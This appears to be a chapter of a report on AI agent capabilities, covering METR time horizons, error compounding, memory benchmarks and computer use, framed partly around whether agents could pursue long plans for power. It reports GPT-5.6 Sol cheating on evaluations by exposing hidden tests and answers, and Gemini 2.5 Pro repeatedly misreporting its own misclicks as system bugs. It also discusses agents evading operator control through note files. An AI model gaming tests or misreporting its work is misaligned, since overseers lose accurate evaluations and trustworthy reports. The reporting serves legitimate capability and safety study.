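An agent working alone on a long task needs several successes in a row, as the novices in the laboratory trial did. Most plans for gaining money or influence involve far more steps than an exam question or a contest problem. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

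### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates.
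2. An agent attempts every task several times, currently six, and software scores each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

The curve can be written as

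P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

where t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That was roughly the case for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15 and 59 minutes. If the curve is flatter, the two horizons are further apart.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start. An experienced employee who already knew the code would need less time for the same work, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do whatever such an employee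 does in two hours.

### The values for 2025 and what came after

METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the newer set.

| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
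| o3 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model had not changed, which shows how much the measurement depends on the choice of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20 per cent, so on the newer tasks GPT-5's horizon is at least about 2 hours 50 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is at least about 4 hours 15 minutes.

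Later values are much less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

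The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Including the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. METR estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon estimate, unless the people METR timed on hard tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easy ones, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

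Equal proportional increases on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

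By June 2026 METR had trouble telling success from cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

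Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update for METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Why small error rates ruin long plans

If a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

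| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which the plan succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | About 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time scores almost the same on a short test as one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time, but the second can carry out a plan ten times as long. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and no model completed one until April 2026.

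Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

P(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

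The model also predicts how far apart the two horizons should be. Setting P to 0.8 gives

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

The next table compares this prediction with METR's results on the original tasks, in minutes. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as reported in a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
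| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found.

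Part of the mismatch arises because the failure rate isn't constant. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped his earlier assumption after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

P(t) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1 this is the constant-rate model. If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and significantly below 1 for every model. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. That gives 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which closes about three quarters of the gap.

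A value of k near 0.48 would explain the rest of the gap. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other agents, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for the others, and Ord says he is puzzled. Chance is a plausible explanation, because METR's interval for the model's 50% horizon on the original tasks ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true value were about three hours, well within that range, the predicted 80% horizon at k = 0.6 would be 27 minutes.

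Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon on the original tasks roughly tripled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. Someone who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five therefore gained much less than someone who needed it to succeed half the time. The lag may have been temporary, because the two horizons had grown at almost the same rate in METR's original data, which went back to 2019.

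At higher reliability, we don't know even roughly how long the horizon is. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and generally gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

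A lower k means a higher success rate on tasks far longer than the 50% horizon. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as each group's own 50% horizon, people would succeed about 20% of the time and agents about 6%. Ord had earlier suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. But the human results combine people of different ability, which by itself makes the combined curve fall more slowly, because the most able keep succeeding at lengths where others fail.

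A mixture of tasks can have the same effect on the curve for agents. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks an agent completes will mostly be easy ones, so its failure rate will seem to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task.

### What repeated runs reveal

METR's repeated runs provide direct evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt for about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent success rate was therefore an average over tasks on which its reliability differed widely.

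If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would succeed on all five attempts for about 34 per cent of the tasks. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, that figure would be about 3 per cent. An employer who knew which third of the tasks GPT-5 could do reliably could delegate those and keep the rest.

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), made this kind of repetition part of the score. An agent uses a shop's or an airline's software to help a customer, played by another language model, while following the company's rules. The benchmark reports the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts:

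passᵏ = average over tasks of pᵢᵏ

Here pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and it succeeded in all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. The second figure would matter to a company handling thousands of requests a day, because customers with identical problems would get different outcomes.

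Models have since improved at such tests, although most of the newest figures come from developers. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt must have been between 62.5 and 92.5 per cent, since it could have answered each remaining question correctly on up to four of the five attempts.

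In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they make mistakes in carrying out the plan. They gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, which left only simple operations such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. Models still became less accurate as the number of steps grew. They were also more likely to make a mistake when the record of the task already contained their own mistakes, and this was true of larger models too. Estimates that assume independent steps are therefore too optimistic for such models.

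Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided that effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in one go. Simple execution was therefore a much smaller obstacle for the best model of August 2025 than for earlier models. Carrying out a business plan is harder because nobody gives the agent the correct next step, and in a long run it may also forget what it was told at the start.

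In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used twelve measures that cover whether an agent succeeds every time, how well it copes with small changes to a task, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm they do. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly while capability had risen considerably. An agent that fails rarely but unpredictably may need as much supervision as one that fails often, because a supervisor can't tell which results to check.

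### New work that takes days

Many long tasks repeat familiar operations, but research requires choosing what to try next. METR's RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents and human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested solutions very quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time.

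These results are from 2024 and predate the five models that supply most of the evidence for 2025. A newer METR test found a similar pattern, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

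GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released in 2026, achieved real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1 per cent speedup, mostly on ideas that fail, but stressed that this estimate is very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

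Volunteers had already found the easier improvements, leaving the agents with harder ones. The contest is therefore a poor test of ordinary engineering but a good test of work at the edge of human knowledge. Such work matters more for gaining power through technology, because rivals can already buy or copy what is well known.

Models still had difficulty choosing what was worth doing in late 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

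Records of real work also suggest shorter horizons than METR's main chart does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks at the company without human help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate per unit of task length were constant, October's 46 per cent success rate would fall to about 21 per cent on tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46). OpenAI's estimate of 35 per cent fits better with Hamilton's finding that this failure rate falls as tasks get longer.

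In October the agents still completed fewer than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, although METR had given a model released in February a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Agents have an advantage on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and scored by software, whereas a researcher's task often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the whole result instead of only what software could check.

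Naam's evidence is a good reason not to equate 12 hours with a day and a half of office work. The trend should still be taken seriously, because the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### Whether checking, retries and voting solve the problem

A developer can respond to unreliable steps by having software check each one and repeat it if it fails, or by running several attempts and taking the most common answer. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, a single attempt at each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per step, the whole plan succeeds about 0.003 per cent of the time. With up to three attempts per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, provided the software correctly identifies every success and failure.

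| Method | Success per step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 0.003% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 97.2% | 6% |
| Up to three attempts, with a check that misses one mistake in ten | 98.8% | 31% |
| Up to three attempts, with a perfect check | 99.9% | 90% |

With a perfect check, an almost hopeless plan becomes likely to succeed, though the extra attempts cost money. The programming contests worked this way, since a judge could test many hundreds of candidate programs. The result depends mostly on how good the check is. A check that misses a tenth of the mistakes cuts the plan's chances from 90 per cent to 31.

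Real attempts are also not independent. If GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks in METR's 90-minute to 3-hour range, a perfect check and unlimited attempts would raise its success rate to only about 67 per cent. Voting doesn't help when a model tends to make the same mistake, because a majority of its attempts will agree on the wrong answer.

Many attempts can make an imperfect check less reliable. The best of a hundred noisy measurements will look like progress even if nothing has improved, which is why METR had to verify the apparent speedups in the training contest. A capable model may also find ways to pass the check without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the developer needs a better check while the model's work is becoming harder to judge.

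Agents can fail even when their work is easy to check. In OpenAI's breakdown of research tasks, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Such code is usually easier to test than a research strategy, so success must also depend on how difficult the work is.

In a plan to gain power, the steps that are hardest to check are often the hardest to repeat. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a clumsy approach to a possible ally may end the relationship.

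## Tests of memory within and across sessions

A plan that runs for months also depends on memory. In June an agent may need to know what it promised a customer in March, although the conversation in which it made the promise ended long ago. People use the word "memory" for at least three things, which work differently in a language model:

- The text in the context window, which the model can use immediately but no longer has once the session ends.
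- Notes outside the model, which the harness saves in a file or database and can put back into the context window later.
- Lasting change from experience. Practice changes a person's brain, and the nearest equivalent in a model is a change to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory within a session as working memory. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which they define as the ability to continually learn new information.

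A deployed model's weights normally stay the same between sessions because writing a reply doesn't change them. Changing them requires a separate training run. A developer could in principle do one after every conversation, but there are good reasons not to. Thousands of users share one set of weights, so the model might reveal to one customer something it learned from another. Training on a little new material can also damage older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And every update would create a slightly different model, to which the developer's earlier safety tests might no longer apply.

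### Finding one sentence in a long text

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The context windows of GPT-2 and GPT-3 held at most about 2,000 tokens, while those of several 2025 models held a million, the length of roughly eight novels.

The size of a context window doesn't measure how well a model uses the text that fits in it. The usual check is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long document and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. Researchers repeat this with the needle at different depths and in documents of different lengths to find where the model starts to miss it.

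Passing the needle-in-a-haystack test shows little. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is short and simple, that it stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that the task is too artificial to predict performance on real ones. The question also tends to repeat the needle's words, so a model can pass by matching words, as a word processor's search function does.

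*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes that shortcut. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Answering who has been to Saxony requires a second inference, from the city to the state.

The benchmark covered twelve models whose developers claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 per cent in short texts to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. At the same length, the open model Llama 3.3 70B found 98.5 per cent of the needles when the question repeated their words, but only 25.9 per cent when the model had to make two inferences.

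Small models still had this weakness in late 2026. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6 per cent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0 per cent at 32,000. On a question-answering test with distracting documents, it fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 per cent over the same range. The performance of such a small model is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, but the contrast confirms that how large the problem appears depends heavily on the test.

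### Why models do worse with longer texts

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the oldest is the position of the information. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions along with 20 Wikipedia passages (about 2,900 tokens in all), only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 per cent of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 63.2 per cent when it came last and 53.8 per cent when it was in the middle. With no passages, it scored 56.1 per cent, slightly better than when it was given the answer in the middle.

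Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 500 of the questions. It did better than the other models but still had more trouble when the passage was in the middle. These results are from 2023, and later models may behave differently.

Distraction is another cause. In an experiment in *UNREAL* (2026), researchers always included the passage with the answer and added others. Passages that a search system had picked as relevant lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the researchers added more. This makes it harder to fix a model's memory with a search engine, because the passages it retrieves by mistake are more distracting than random ones.

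A third explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives every token a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Every additional token adds to the denominator, so the relevant token's share shrinks as the text gets longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose all irrelevant tokens score 0, a token linked to the question only by an inference scores 8, and one repeating the question's words scores 12.

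| Irrelevant tokens | Weight of a token linked by inference | Weight of a token with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 32,000 | 9% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

This would explain why needle tests with matching words are so much easier. Real models compute attention many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so they can recover some of what a single computation loses.

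Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the facts and the question. One task tested the recall of several items at once by giving the model the values of 50 variables and asking it to add up three of them.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 96 per cent of these sums right without filler. Adding about 7,000 tokens of essays lowered its score by 59 points, although its score for reciting the problem word for word fell by only 8. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, which contains almost nothing distracting, and the score still fell by 48 points at 30,000 tokens. When they masked the filler so that the model's attention could not reach it, the score still fell by 50 points.

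Masking the filler left no extra text to distract the model or dilute its attention, so the only difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues connect the performance loss to training, which gives models less practice with some positions than others.

The larger models in the study were much less affected. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 87.8 to 80.8 per cent, but Gemini's rose from 83.2 to 89.4. The paper's summary reports losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent, but the clearest large losses came from two small open models. For the leading models of 2025, length alone was probably a smaller problem than finding the right information among similar material. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) also identifies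 finding the evidence as the main difficulty.

Du and colleagues tested a simple remedy for models that can find the relevant facts but not use them. They had the model copy out those facts, then gave it only the facts and the question. On arithmetic problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, the other small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about collections of documents, because long inputs had lowered its score less.

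### Remembering earlier conversations

An assistant's history spans many separate conversations, and few of the facts in them look important at the time. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory for such facts with 500 questions. The questions draw on one to six past sessions, which the researchers mixed with unrelated ones. The user usually reveals a fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance after buying a car. Some questions require combining several sessions, working out dates or noticing that a fact has changed. In 30 of the questions, the history doesn't contain the answer, so the assistant should say it doesn't know.

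The standard version has about 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens, per question. GPT-4o answered 87.0 per cent of the questions correctly when given only the relevant sessions, and 60.6 per cent when given the whole history. Most of its mistakes on the whole history therefore came from having to pick out the relevant sessions.

The researchers also tested two products that kept notes on their users. In August 2024, people held three to six conversations with each product and then asked it a question in a new session.

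| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the complete conversations | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT's memory with GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT's memory with GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze's memory with GPT-4o | 33.0% |

ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversations went on, while Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned indirectly. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that a more capable model does not automatically keep better notes. With only 97 questions, part of that difference could be due to chance.

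Those products are now two years old. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems score between 68 and 85 per cent on LongMemEval, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. It adds that every answer on the benchmark is a fact that someone explicitly stated. A system can be among the best at recalling such facts and still be very bad at predicting how a particular person reasons, which an assistant would need to know before making decisions for that person.

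*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness of such tests. If the history is stitched together from unrelated conversations, the relevant part is easy to pick out. The paper's benchmark, BEAM, has 100 invented conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each with one user and a continuous story. Each conversation has 20 questions that people checked, two for each of ten abilities. For most questions, another model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point it should contain.

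The table gives average scores, in per cent, for two of the four models. With "Search", the model saw only the five exchanges most similar to the question. "Combined notes" is the team's own system, which adds recent messages and a running file of notes to the search results.

| Conversation length | Llama 4 Maverick: whole text | Search | Combined notes | Gemini 2.0 Flash: whole text | Search | Combined notes |
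|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 24 | 32 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| 1 million | 26 | 31 | 34 | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| 10 million | 10 | 25 | 27 | 12 | 22 | 19 |

No model could hold a whole conversation of 10 million tokens, so at that length the "whole text" columns show each model's score when it received only the latest part that fit. Among the shorter conversations, length explains surprisingly little about the scores. Llama did about as well at a million tokens as at 100,000, and both models scored low even on the shortest conversations.

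The models scored lowest on resolving contradictions, where none exceeded about 5 per cent at any length or with any method. If a user said in one conversation that she had never managed staff and in another that she used to run a team of ten, the models rarely resolved the conflict. They did best at declining to answer when the information was missing, but a model with poor memory can also do well on this. At 10 million tokens, Gemini scored 75 per cent on those questions but 7.5 per cent on recalling facts.

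None of the four models was among the best of 2025, and neither benchmark comes with a human baseline. Most people would also forget a remark about car insurance from 50 conversations ago unless they had written it down. Later work has not always used stronger models. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) ran its BEAM tests on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, presumably because processing so much text is expensive.

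### What each kind of note loses

Developers have three main ways of carrying information from one session to the next, and most products mix them.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Software stores old conversations, searches them for passages similar to the new question and gives the model the best matches | Facts that don't resemble the question, and anything that depends on the conversation as a whole |
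| Note file | The model writes down what seems important and reads the file in later sessions | Whatever seemed unimportant at the time, and older facts that it overwrites |
| Compaction | When the text gets too long, a model replaces it with a summary | Details, reasons and exact wording |

Retrieval usually compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. The software then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This works well for looking up a single fact but poorly for an overview. On BEAM's million-token conversations, Llama scored 20.7 per cent on summaries when it read the text and 14.5 per cent with search. The combined notes raised the score to 31.5 per cent. The combined system did best with 15 retrieved passages and slightly worse with 20, so retrieving more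 does not always help.

Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with notes. Reducing conversations to individual facts lowered the overall score because it lost information, but it made questions that spanned several sessions easier.

Compaction loses information gradually. Whenever the notes in the BEAM system exceed 30,000 tokens, a small model condenses them to 15,000. A fact from the first week therefore has to survive every later round of compaction. If a minor detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one round, its chance of surviving ten is about 60 per cent.

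The differences matter most when a fact changes. Suppose a charity uses an agent to run its annual dinner. In session 1, the director mentions that Anna is their contact at the main sponsor. In session 3, the director asks for help with a farewell card, because Anna is joining a rival company and Ben will take over her work. In session 40, months later, the director asks the agent to send the sponsor next year's confidential budget.

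If the agent has the entire history in its context window, it has to find the farewell card among some 90,000 tokens (about 2,300 per session). The request is about a sponsor and a budget, and the card mentions neither, so the agent must make the connection itself, as in NoLiMa.

A search for "sponsor" and "contact" will probably return session 1, with Anna's name, and may well miss session 3. If it does, the agent sends the budget to someone who now works for a rival, with no sign of the mistake in its search results.

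With a note file, the result depends on what the agent records in session 3. It must realise that a request for a card means its entry about the sponsor needs updating. If it replaces Anna with Ben, session 40 goes well, although the agent may later be unable to explain why the old emails went to Anna. If it adds Ben without a date or an explanation, it will later find two contacts and have to guess. A summary written in session 20 could easily keep the sponsor's contact and drop the card.

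A record of when each fact was true would solve much of this, and Wu and colleagues improved retrieval for questions about time by storing dates with facts and narrowing the search to the right period. In the BEAM tests at a million tokens, all four models scored between 6 and 16 per cent on questions about changed facts when they worked from the conversation itself. Search raised those scores, but only to between 28 and 38 per cent.

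### Whether longer windows and better notes are enough

Many researchers think that agents will need continual learning, in which experience changes the model itself. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, Mollick treats the lack of it as a major source of jaggedness. He writes that models don't learn new tasks permanently, and that this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. Without memory, models would struggle with many jobs that people can do, even if they were superhuman at other things.

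The argument for this view is that skills are harder to write down than facts. A new lawyer can write down a judge's name and the court's deadlines, but she would find it much harder to write down what she learns from a year of watching which arguments annoy the judge. A colleague who read her notes would not be as good as she is. Notes also take up room in the context window, so an agent that kept adding to them would eventually run into the problems models have with long texts.

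People who expect notes and longer windows to suffice can point out that models already learn within a session. A model that sees a few examples of a new format can usually follow it without any change to its weights. If the window could hold a year of work and the model used all of it well, the distinction between learning and reading would matter much less. Windows grew several hundredfold in about five years, and the larger models in Du's experiments were far less sensitive to length than the small ones. Notes also have advantages over weights, because an operator can read them, correct them, or delete them at a client's request.

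For facts, the LongMemEval results support the second group. GPT-4o lost 26 points when it had to find the relevant sessions itself, and better search could in principle recover all of them. *UNREAL* also found that, on a separate benchmark, selections of passages of any size worked better than the full text.

These tests consist of questions about past conversations, so they don't measure skill. An employer wants to know whether an agent makes fewer mistakes in its sixth month than in its first. A better experiment would give one agent its notes from six months in a job, give another agent none, and compare both with a new employee over the same period. If the agent with notes improved as much as the person did, the case for changing the model's weights would be weak.

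The two sides also disagree less about the near future than they seem to. Mollick compares such weaknesses to what the historian Thomas Hughes called reverse salients, single problems that hold back a whole system. Laboratories concentrate on these problems, and solving one can suddenly improve the whole system. Mollick thinks memory may be one of them and expects little warning before such an improvement.

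### What weak memory costs an agent

In a plan that lasts months, the reasons for a decision can matter more than the decision. Suppose an agent chose a bank because the bank did not ask who owned the account. If a summary keeps the bank's name but drops the reason, the agent may not realise it has to move the money when the bank changes its rules. The mistake would be hard to spot because each step would look sensible to anyone who had read only the summary.

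An ally expects the agent to remember favours, confidences and promises, and will notice if it contradicts itself. Deception is harder because the agent must also keep track of what it told each person. The BEAM scores for contradictions suggest that the models tested would have done this badly over long conversations. A fraud avoids the problem if it takes only one short chat or if a human criminal keeps the records.

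On-the-job learning is probably the greatest loss. An agent that misjudges a negotiation in January will tend to misjudge a similar one in June unless someone recorded the lesson and the agent finds it. A human rival who started with less knowledge could overtake it by learning from experience.

Reliance on notes also makes an agent easier to control. To pursue a plan against its operator's wishes over many sessions, an agent would have to leave itself instructions in a file, where the operator could read or delete them.

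## Computer use and unfamiliar environments

An agent with perfect notes still has to act on them, and most shops, banks and public offices deal with customers through websites designed for people. An agent that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can reach these services without waiting for anyone to build a special connection. It will also keep encountering programs it has never used, so it has to be able to figure out how they work.

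### How an agent uses a computer

A computer-use agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at specific coordinates or text to type. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. In some set-ups, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the model also receives structured information about what is on the screen.

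A person watches the pointer move and adjusts the mouse, but the model has to specify a position from a static screenshot. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still fail because of a small error in position.

A missed click matters mainly because the agent may not notice it. The next screenshot may look the same whether the click missed, the page is slow or the button is broken. An agent that picks the wrong explanation will try the wrong fix.

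This happened repeatedly to Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Village, the public experiment that included the T-shirt shop. Besides the problem with the "Publish" button, Gemini reported that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to proceed, that it could no longer reach its designs folder, and that Gmail had failed when it tried to ask for help. According to AI Digest, most of these problems were also misclicks or similar mistakes. Clicking again more carefully might have been enough in some cases, but Gemini was looking for a fault in the system.

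Gemini also returned to blaming the system after being corrected. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* says Gemini had coined names for many apparent system failures by the time the project's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini then recorded in its memory that the failures came from its own mistakes, but in a later chess tournament it again reported "game-breaking bugs". According to AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the model withdraws such claims only when someone shows it the logs. These are anecdotes about one model, so they don't show how common the problem was.

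### Short tasks on a desktop computer

The best-known test of computer use in 2025 was *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie and colleagues. It has 369 tasks on a real operating system, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. A program grades each task only on the final state of the machine. College students completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each, while the best agent of early 2024 completed about 12 per cent.

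Agents improved quickly during 2025. AIgazine, citing a researcher at Anthropic, reports that the best models passed 40 per cent by the middle of the year and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 61 per cent by October. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent and the best agent system at 90.2 per cent.

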